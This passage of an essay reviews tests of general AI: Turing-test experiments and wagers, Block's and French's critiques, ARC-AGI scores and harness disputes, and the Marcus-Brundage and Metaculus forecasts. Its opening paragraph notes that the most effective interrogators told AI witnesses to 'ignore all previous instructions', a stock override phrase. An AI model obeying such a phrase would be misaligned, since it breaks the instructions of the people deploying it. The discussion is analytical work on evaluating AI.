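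The interrogators did not press very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried these tactics, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with. Still, a judge who wanted Kapor to win would probably start with these tactics.

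### Longer and tougher tests

In a later experiment, Jones and Bergen gave 205 people from Prolific 15 minutes per game, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Over 396 games, interrogators mistook GPT-5 for the person 59% of the time, Llama 3.1 56% of the time and ELIZA 17% of the time. The difference between GPT-5's rate and 50% was only marginally significant.

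Llama's results are better evidence of the effect of extra time, because both experiments used the same Llama model. Its score among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but interrogators in the five-minute study also did better against Llama when games lasted longer. A test with a 15-minute limit can't show whether two hours would help them a lot more or whether they would run out of useful questions after twenty minutes.

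People have a modest advantage over the machine in other formats. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to distinguish real group discussions from ones written by language models, and they were right 61% of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to identify, though people reading a finished discussion can't question the participants. *Who are you?* describes an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute, one-on-one chats. They correctly identified their partner as human or bot in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a bot.

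None of these comes close to the wager's terms. The 15-minute experiment is the nearest:

| | Turing | The wager | Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | An "average" interrogator | Three, whom a committee selects | Members of the public |
| Human opponents | One | Three, unknown to the judges | One per game |
| Time | Five minutes, in the forecast only | Two hours with each candidate | 15 minutes, shared between two candidates |
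| Verdict | Which of the two is which | Human or machine for each of four, plus a ranking | Which of the two is human |
| Pass mark | As many mistakes as in the game with a man and a woman | Two of three judges fooled, and a rank that matches two foils | Judges not significantly better than chance |
| Amount of testing | Unspecified | At least three trials | 396 games |

Jones and Bergen have a much larger sample than the wager would, since three trials of the wager would produce only nine verdicts on the computer. But if their interrogators divided the time equally, they spent seven and a half minutes on each candidate, a sixteenth of what the wager allows. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work. Nobody appears to have run the wager's full protocol. Anyone who says that the machines still have to pass a two-hour test isn't adding a new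 requirement, because Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on two hours in 2002.

Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to the users of Metaculus, and on 30 October 2025, the date of the latest available estimate, 525 forecasters gave him an 85% chance. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median date of 10 May 2029 in the same month, from 175 forecasters. That median implies a chance of only a little over 50% by the end of 2029. The difference may mean that forecasters expect the wager's committee to choose less demanding judges, or only that different people answered. (A long adversarial Turing test is also one part of Metaculus's question about the first general AI system.)

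### Block's table

A computer that passes under the wager's rules may still not be intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument for this in 1981, with an imaginary machine that does no thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of a given length. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the exchange so far and sends the next line.

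The machine would pass, since intelligent people judged its replies sensible. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the table. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it, so no test of behaviour alone can determine whether it is intelligent. The lookup table of answers about halting programs raised the same difficulty for tests of Penrose's view.

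The obvious reply is that nobody could build this machine. Suppose a judge had only 1,000 sensible messages to choose from at each turn, which is a large underestimate. A conversation in which the judge sends 11 messages, about as many as in Jones and Bergen's longer games, would require 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, stored replies. Gonçalves cites a calculation by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that a machine relying on memory alone could keep up a conversation for less than a minute, even if its memory had the information capacity of the known universe.

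This makes Block's example much less important in practice, but it doesn't refute him, because he needs only the possibility of such a machine to show that passing the test and being intelligent are different things. A real computer that passes can't be using a complete table, so it must have some more compact way of producing sensible replies. It might understand what the judge is asking, or it might rely on tricks such as changing the subject and blaming its ignorance on its age, as Eugene Goostman did. Such tricks are harder to sustain in a two-hour interview, so a pass under the wager's rules would be much better evidence of intelligence than a pass in five minutes.

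Turing had considered something similar in a 1951 talk. He said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but that this would hardly be "an adequate proof". He expected it to give itself away by repeating the same mistake, because it could not correct itself or accept correction. A machine that learned from experience would impress him more. A judge in the wager could test for such learning by inventing a card game, explaining the rules and playing a few hands. Gonçalves thinks transformers already come close to what Turing had in mind, since they learn from data and nobody programs their replies in advance.

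Block's argument doesn't apply to a machine that fails the test. Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would do badly at the imitation game, but he said this needn't trouble anyone if a machine did well.

### French's questions

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the Turing test was too hard. He accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought a judge with the right questions could detect anything that had not lived as a human being. These questions probe what he called the subcognitive level, the network of associations that people build up without noticing.

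French suggested asking the candidates to rate odd combinations from 0 to 10, such as pens as weapons, dry leaves as hiding places or banana splits as medicine. Other questions used invented words, such as how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. No book contains the answers, but people agree about them to some extent. The judge would ask a sample of people the same questions beforehand and then see which candidate's ratings were further from theirs.

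Kapor's argument about bodies and experience is close to this one, but French's version is easier to test. Peter Turney tested it in 2001 with a program that had no body and used only a search engine, which indexed about 350 million web pages. The program measured how strongly two terms go together by their pointwise mutual information:

> PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the proportions of pages that contain each term, and p(a, b) is the proportion that contain both. Suppose that out of 100 million pages, "pens" is on 1 million and "weapons" is on 500,000. If the terms were unrelated, they would appear together on about 5,000 pages. If they appear together on 20,000, four times as many, the score is log₂ 4 = 2. A higher score suggests a higher rating.

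Turney reported that the program gave appropriate answers to a sample of French's questions. This refutes the claim that a machine without human experience can't answer such questions. The program could answer them because people leave traces of their associations in what they write. The result doesn't show that the program would match people's ratings over a long list, and a few good answers may not refute French's claim about an entire test. French later became more optimistic, suggesting in a 2012 article in *Science* that enormous records of human experience might eventually enable a computer to pass the test.

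Current models have learned from far more text than Turney's search engine covered, and with a much better method. Results on French's own questions are hard to find, but there is some related evidence. In Jones and Bergen's study, asking about human experiences was among the interrogators' least effective strategies. They suggest that the training data contain plenty of writing about love or the feel of wind on one's face. But a model can describe the wind well and still rate banana splits strangely. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what French proposed. It reports 72,191 short tests with 37 AI systems on six tasks, including word association. The gap in the title covers all six tasks, so it doesn't show how close the machines came on word association.

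Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by asking a few hundred people to rate 200 combinations. The combinations would need to be new because French's examples have been in print since 1990 and models may have seen them. Researchers would then compare the model's distance from the average rating with the distances of individual people in a new group, since individual people also give odd ratings. If the model was further from the average than nearly everyone in the new group, French would have found a difference that ordinary conversation misses.

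If a computer passes a test that includes such questions, Turney's result is a reason not to conclude that it has had anything like human experience, since it may have learned the associations from text. If it fails, the judges will have learned that it isn't like a person, but it could still be intelligent. French illustrated this with an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders' philosophers decide that something can fly only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen, so aeroplanes and bats both fail. If the judges identify the computer in 2029 by how it rates banana splits, Kapor will win the wager fairly, but nobody should take the result as evidence that the computer can't think.

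## ARC-AGI

French's questions would expose a machine because it has not lived a human life. The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a test that relies as little as possible on what people learn from experience. In 2019 he published a definition of intelligence and a set of puzzles based on it. The test is now called ARC-AGI and has had three versions.

### From a definition to a puzzle

Chollet argued that a machine's intelligence shouldn't be judged by its skill at a task, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. A program that beats every human at Go may be unable to play draughts. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.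 If Ann plays a new card game well after three hands and Ben needs 3,000, Ann is more intelligent by this definition, unless she already knew a similar game.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. That seems fair, and the test is interesting even if it measures only a sign of intelligence.

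To measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, a test must use tasks that are new to whoever takes it and give only a few examples of each, so that nobody can succeed by collecting statistics. The tasks should also require the same background knowledge from people and machines. Chollet therefore limited that knowledge to what nearly everyone knows from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that a closed line has an inside.

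The first version consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style:

- **Example 1.** A black grid contains a closed green loop and, elsewhere, one red cell. Afterwards the inside of the loop is red and the single cell has gone.
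- **Example 2.** There are two closed loops of different shapes and one blue cell. Afterwards both loops are blue inside and the cell has gone.
- **Example 3.** There are two loops, one with a gap in its side, and one yellow cell. Afterwards only the loop without a gap is yellow inside, and the cell has gone.
- **Test.** There are four loops, two of them with gaps, and one orange cell.

The answer is to fill the two closed loops with orange, leave the others empty and delete the single cell. Most people would work this out quickly, even though they have never seen the rule before and nobody has told them that gaps matter. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version.

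### How the grid puzzles fell

Programs did badly on these puzzles for years. In the first public contest, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by further training a network on each new puzzle's examples before answering. Language models that answered without writing out their reasoning scored poorly, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that they still did in March 2026.

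OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI in December 2024 (Maginative, *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*). On 400 public puzzles, its cheaper setting scored 82.8% and cost $6,677, or about $17 per puzzle (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). The stronger setting scored 91.5% on the same puzzles with about 172 times the computation, which would have cost nearly $2,900 per puzzle if the cost rose in proportion.

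*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI had trained o3 on similar puzzles. "Cheated" is too strong, but the complaint is reasonable under Chollet's definition, which counts training as experience. A person who had practised on a thousand of these puzzles would also seem more intelligent than they are.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out on 24 March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules harder, for example by requiring several in sequence or giving a shape a symbolic meaning. People need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. At its launch, ARC Prize (2025) said that at least two people had solved every puzzle within two attempts, while reasoning systems scored in single digits and plain language models scored zero. The table shows how the scores moved:

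| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% | – |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, preview | 87.5% | – |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | 3% at most |
| 2025 | Contest winner | – | 24% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The April 2025 scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), and the July 2026 scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Contest entries ran under tight computing limits, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the commercial models. Costs have fallen a lot since the o3 preview. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 scores over 90% on both versions at a negligible cost per task.

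ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of the rise in scores. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. Those are the codes ARC-AGI uses, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, as the public puzzles have been online for years, but not how much of its score came from practice.

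### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the game code-named tu93, for example, the player has to get through a sort of maze, past guards and moving patrols, and discover all of this by trying things. Each game has several levels that combine its rules in harder ways.

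Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the grids. Because developers can't see the hidden games, they also come close to the data that Landgrebe and Smith predicted would defeat machines. But outsiders can't check the scores. *Schema* (2026), which presents a system for playing these games, could use only the public set.

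The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, its score for that level is (*h*/*a*)². Twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight: in a five-level game, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the total and level 5 for 5/15. The final score is the average over all the games. Some examples show how differently machines can arrive at a number:

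- A machine that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as people scores 25%.
- A machine that matches people on levels 1 to 3 and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.
- A machine that finishes only level 1, with five times as many actions as people, scores 1/15 of 4%, or about 0.3%. The testers stop it at that point anyway.

There is a small bonus for beating people on a level, but it can't make up for levels left unfinished.

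ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. A game had to meet this requirement to qualify, but many people still failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the public games that the average tester would score 48% under the formula applied to machines. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every game at a good pace, which few individuals would manage.

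No commercial model reached 1% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, measured against the second-best of the ten people. In April the foundation's revised paper instead compared models with the median person who finished the level, and Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Later models scored higher, with 1.5% for Opus 4.8, 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. EconoTimes (2026) still gave these two figures in late October, and no newer record seems to have appeared.

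### Two scores for one model

A player takes hundreds of actions in a game, so it matters what a model can remember from one action to the next. ARC Prize's original harness showed a model its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but deleted its private reasoning after every action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part as well. OpenAI complained about this in July 2026. Its staff switched on two settings that its own products use, one that keeps the private reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

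Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize had good reason to exclude such harnesses, because one from Duke University had raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one public game and left it at 0% on another.

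ARC Prize now reports two results for each model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs on the hidden games, for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
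|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The set has 55 games, and the best runs cost about $475 per game on the Standard harness and $342 with the adapter. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

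The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's figure comes from the standard test. But its headline goes too far, since the adapter contains no strategies for the games and preserves only what Astra had already worked out. MAKER didn't need such a memory in Tower of Hanoi, but a player in an unfamiliar game does, because the screen doesn't show what the player found out fifty moves ago.

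Which figure matters depends on the limit in question:

- *No system built on a language model can work out an unfamiliar game without instructions.* Both figures refute this, and so did Claude Opus 5 in July.
- *No such system can do it with as few actions as people need.* The 99.9% refutes this if the harness counts as part of the system. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.
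- *No such system can match people when its only memory is the notes it writes.* This still stands, at 62.7%.

The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. People would probably do badly if they forgot their thoughts after every move, though nobody has tested this.

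### What ARC Prize said before and after

When o3 did well on the first version of ARC-AGI, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He also predicted that it might score under 30% on the upcoming second version, where a smart person would score over 95%. He was right, as the o3 that OpenAI released scored 3% at most. But in a 2019 paper he had presented the puzzles as a measure of general fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems without relying on learned knowledge. A reader of that paper might fairly have expected a larger concession than ARC Prize's later phrase, "non-zero fluid intelligence".

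By the time AI systems were beating the second version, the foundation had a more specific account of what they lacked. *ARC-AGI-3* holds that reasoning models do well only where they have enough knowledge of the field and a program can check their answers, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on these conditions. Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores on the third version would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

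The scores then improved very rapidly, and ARC Prize kept to this. It called Astra's result a step change and wrote that the model "clears this bar", though it did not claim that Astra was AGI. It also admitted that its staff had been wrong, before the launch, to expect that machines that solved a game would need far more exploration than people. Once a leading model had worked out the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

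Chollet's definition divides skill by all the experience behind it, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. If a company trained its model on thousands of similar games, that training would not lower the score. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This is one small test of a different model, and it doesn't show that Astra had such practice. But Astra's result is evidence only of human-level efficiency inside a new game, which is narrower than the efficiency Chollet defined.

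### When no easy task is left

In the same 2024 post, Chollet wrote that we will know general intelligence has arrived when creating tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes "simply impossible".

This reverses the usual position of sceptics and enthusiasts. Here the enthusiast makes the sweeping claim, that no such task exists, and a single counterexample refutes it. As Chollet worded the criterion, it can be met only provisionally, since somebody might later think of such a task.

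It could still support a good test if both sides agreed on what counts as easy and hard. They might count a task as easy if at least two of ten members of the public finish it at the first attempt within 20 minutes, and as hard if a frozen version of the machine fails it most of the time. Suppose designers then devise 300 easy tasks and none is hard. If 1% of the tasks they tend to devise were hard, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true share is probably lower. This result doesn't cover tasks that other designers would think of, which is a good reason to offer a large prize and let anyone enter. The machine should be frozen because its developers could otherwise train it to solve each counterexample as it appeared.

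The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a task. Clearing the table in a stranger's kitchen is easy for most people, so the criterion will take much longer to meet if robots are included. Rating banana splits as medicine is also easy for people, but a machine that gave odd answers might just be unlike us rather than less capable. Chollet's restriction to childhood knowledge avoids much of this problem, but it means testing a narrower kind of generality.

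### Whether ARC Prize moved the target

The order of events is the best evidence in ARC Prize's favour. It held a preview contest for the third version in July and August 2025, when the second was still far from beaten, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the new games before they came out. So the foundation did not invent them to rescue a claim that had just failed. Its stated aim is still to measure the gap between machines and people, and the test has to change as that gap shrinks. Rule changes after the third version's launch mostly helped the machines.

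*ARC-AGI-3* itself calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". A benchmark built from tasks that are easy for people and hard for current systems will start with low machine scores. Each version also tested something different: first finding a rule, then combining rules, then exploring and setting goals. The squared penalty made the early scores lower than the machines' play warranted. Anyone who took "below 1%" in March as a sign of what language models can't do was proved wrong within six months.

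ARC Prize's tests have a good record as measures of progress but a poor one as evidence of barriers. The foundation mostly presents them as measures of progress, though its publicity has encouraged people to treat each launch as the discovery of a barrier. The first version lasted about five years, the second at most 16 months and the third less than six months, so a near-zero score on a fourth would be weak evidence of a permanent limit.

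The fourth version may not consist of tasks that are easy for people. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems. Members of the public can't do the latter in 20 minutes at a testing centre. If the next benchmark is hard for people too, a low score on it won't bear on Chollet's criterion, and someone else will have to keep looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

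## The Marcus-Brundage wager and other lists of tasks

ARC-AGI tests a fairly narrow kind of ability with many puzzles and games. Another way to test for general intelligence is to list a few very different tasks, in the hope that only a general system could do most of them. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a wager on ten such tasks on 30 December 2024. Marcus wins if AI systems can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. The wager is still open.

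### The terms

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* takes its tasks from two lists that Marcus proposed in 2023 and 2024. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Each has promised to donate his sum even if he wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. At these odds, the wager favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%. Marcus and Brundage ask readers not to infer from the odds that Marcus lacks confidence.

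Brundage would need to be very sure of nearly every task to be that confident. If each task independently had a 90% chance of success, he would win about 93% of the time, but at 80% per task he would win only 68% of the time. The tasks aren't independent, though, since one better model could help with all of them. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

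Ten completely separate systems, one for each task, would not count. Some tailoring is allowed, on the grounds that nobody writes a great screenplay without having seen a film. Each task is also limited to roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide, and may consult anyone and take months. The judges are supposed to determine whether a task was feasible by the deadline, even if nobody had built a system for it. This protects Brundage if a task has no commercial value, but the judges may have to rule on a task that no machine has been tried on.

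The first four tasks are things that ordinary adults can do, the next two need an expert, and the last four would stretch the most accomplished people. The second column is a rough estimate, from the wording alone, of how far two careful judges would agree:

| Task | Agreement | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise and explain it | Fairly high | Most plot questions have right answers, but jokes and motives may not |
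| 2. Read new novels and answer questions, including about what is only implied | Fairly high | As for films |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Medium | Judges can check facts, but "engaging" is a matter of taste |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Fairly high | Judges can watch the play, but "almost any" is vague |
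| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Medium | A clerk can look up every case, but lawyers differ on what persuades |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language | Medium | Tests can find bugs but can't show that none are left |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Low | Even prize juries disagree |
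| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Low | As for books |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Low | The importance of a discovery may take decades to emerge |
| 10. Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check | High | A proof checker does most of the judging |

Tasks 7 to 9 must also involve little or no human help. Brundage can lose at most two tasks and still win the wager, so he has to win at least one of these three even if he wins all the others. The result may therefore depend on the vaguest criteria in the list.

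The last task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. Marcus and Brundage made the wording more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task's structure and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had devised it. A system now has to succeed on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or on results that somebody could trace back to those libraries with a limited amount of extra reading. Marcus and Brundage describe this as a softening, because an arbitrary proof may rest on decades of work that nobody has formalised. The standard is still demanding, since a system that handles 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. It would need a success rate of about 97% for an even chance.

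Nobody has revised "Pulitzer-caliber" or "paradigm-shifting" in this way. Commenters on Marcus and Brundage's post found other gaps. One pointed out that the terms don't specify how often a system has to succeed, so writing one good legal brief by luck might count. Another objected that 10,000 lines could be an operating system's core or a simple website, and that some programming languages express far more logic per line than others.

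### How the tasks stand in late 2026

In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of the year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor marked this prediction correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, judging that AI could "perhaps" pass the novel test but that no system could do four of the tasks. Hers seems to be the only public verdict on the list, and models have improved a lot since then. The film test requires understanding pictures, sound and comic timing as well as the skills tested by the novel test, so a system that passed the novel test wouldn't necessarily pass the film test.

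The evidence is strongest for video games. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can work out an unfamiliar game without instructions, although those games wait for the player to move and are much smaller than commercial ones. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Anthropic's Fable model finished a remake of the game in June in about 50 hours. Both games are decades old and have many online guides, so neither is new in the wager's sense. Agents did worse at *Slay the Spire*, a card game with adjustable difficulty. They won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest setting and none of 21 runs two settings higher. But the task requires only the basics, and it looks like the one of the ten that Brundage is closest to winning.

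Translating proofs has probably become much easier too. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents recently settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and formal proof checkers verified the results. A system that can write a new proof in checkable form has much of the skill the task requires, but it would still have to interpret other people's prose in 20 different fields, including skipped steps and phrases like "it is easy to see".

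It is harder to tell how close machines are to writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. A programmer would normally need weeks to write and test that much. METR's time horizons are trustworthy only up to about 16 hours of human work, and they are based on succeeding half the time, while the task requires succeeding "reliably". But AI agents can run their own tests and fix what they find, so the length of the program may matter less than how easily they can check each part.

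Legal briefs and obituaries must both be factually accurate and well written. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A harness can now look up every citation before anybody files the brief, so the factual requirement looks achievable at the permitted cost. Checking citations does not ensure that the brief would persuade a court. Marcus and Brundage later specified that the obituaries should match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, which gives the judges at least some basis for comparison.

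The prize-level writing tasks look furthest away. Planned Obsolescence remarks on how poor AI agents' writing still is, and judged in August that no AI had turned a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure game as good as one of the admired human examples. This evidence is indirect and rests on one person's taste. Two AI models, one of them Fable itself, also did much of the scoring, though they agreed that this milestone was unmet. AI has progressed faster in scientific discovery than in fiction, so if Brundage wins one of the three vaguest tasks, it will probably be the discovery task, provided the judges think that some result has shifted a paradigm.

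Neither man seems to have published a task-by-task assessment. In 2025 Brundage expected "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. In 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on individual tasks, however impressive, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Yet Marcus had agreed with Brundage in 2024 that success on eight of the wager's ten tasks would be strong evidence that a system was general. These positions are compatible, because strong evidence can fall short of proof and the wager's tasks are much broader than a typical benchmark. But if Brundage won, Marcus would have to concede more than he seems ready to concede in the 2026 essay.

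### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The forecasting site Metaculus has asked since January 2020 when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to meet all four criteria:

- It can reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are pronoun puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the solver has to work out what "it" refers to.
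- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It learns the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post from 2023, argues that the first criterion is the hardest because it is the only one that lets somebody search for the machine's weak points. In the 2018 final, each of four judges had 25 minutes with one person and one program. To win silver, a program had to fool at least half the judges. As in the Kapor-Kurzweil wager, even a perfect imitator would sometimes fail, since it would fool at least two of the four judges only about 69% of the time.

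In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the community's median date was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025. By the end of September it had moved seven months later, to 21 November 2027. By 26 July 2026 it was 23 August 2028, a total shift of 16 months in about 11 months.

The passage of time could explain this change, even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that the announcement would come by 9 January 2026, and it didn't. Once that quarter of the probability is removed, the median of what remains is the date by which they had previously given a 62.5% chance. That date lay between the old median, in April 2027, and the old 75% date, in June 2030, and the midpoint of those two is November 2028. So forecasters could have arrived at roughly August 2028 just by learning that nobody had yet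 announced a success.

Forecasters have for years discussed two possible reasons why nobody had. In the 2023 discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible?*, one commenter thought the Loebner test was still out of reach, partly because a judge could test a model on board games, which GPT-4 played badly. Another suggested that OpenAI might already be able to build such a system, in which case the main uncertainty was when anybody would find it worthwhile. In 2026 a bettor on a similar question, *AGI when?*, sold his shares because he thought that somebody would have to bother to run the test, and that companies train their leading models not to appear human.

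The tests themselves are also a problem. The Loebner Prize last used judges in 2018, and the organisers then discontinued it. Metaculus had to resolve a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, as "Ambiguous". Companies rarely disclose how many SAT papers are in their training data. A model might also fail the Turing test by refusing to explain how to make a weapon or by knowing the exact population of Norway.

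The most relevant evidence on capability is Jones and Bergen's 15-minute experiment, which used the same arrangement as the Loebner final and which GPT-5 passed. But the judges were members of the public, and Metaculus's moderators have said that the criterion requires reasonably well-informed judges who try to catch the machine out. The discussions don't give a way to tell how much of the delay is due to missing tests and how much to the models' limitations. Missing tests probably account for much of it, since the median date moved later while models improved greatly. But without a trial with expert judges, nobody can rule out that the models would fail.

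When GPT-4 came out, a forum user asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI, since GPT-4 already seemed intelligent enough. Erich Grunewald replied, in the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), that they were forecasting when the question's specific criteria would be met, not weak AGI itself. People who quote the median date as a forecast of general intelligence overlook this distinction.

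### Barnett and Besiroglu's offer

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong claimed that there was a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 (Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*). They would win if no more than one of these seven things happened:

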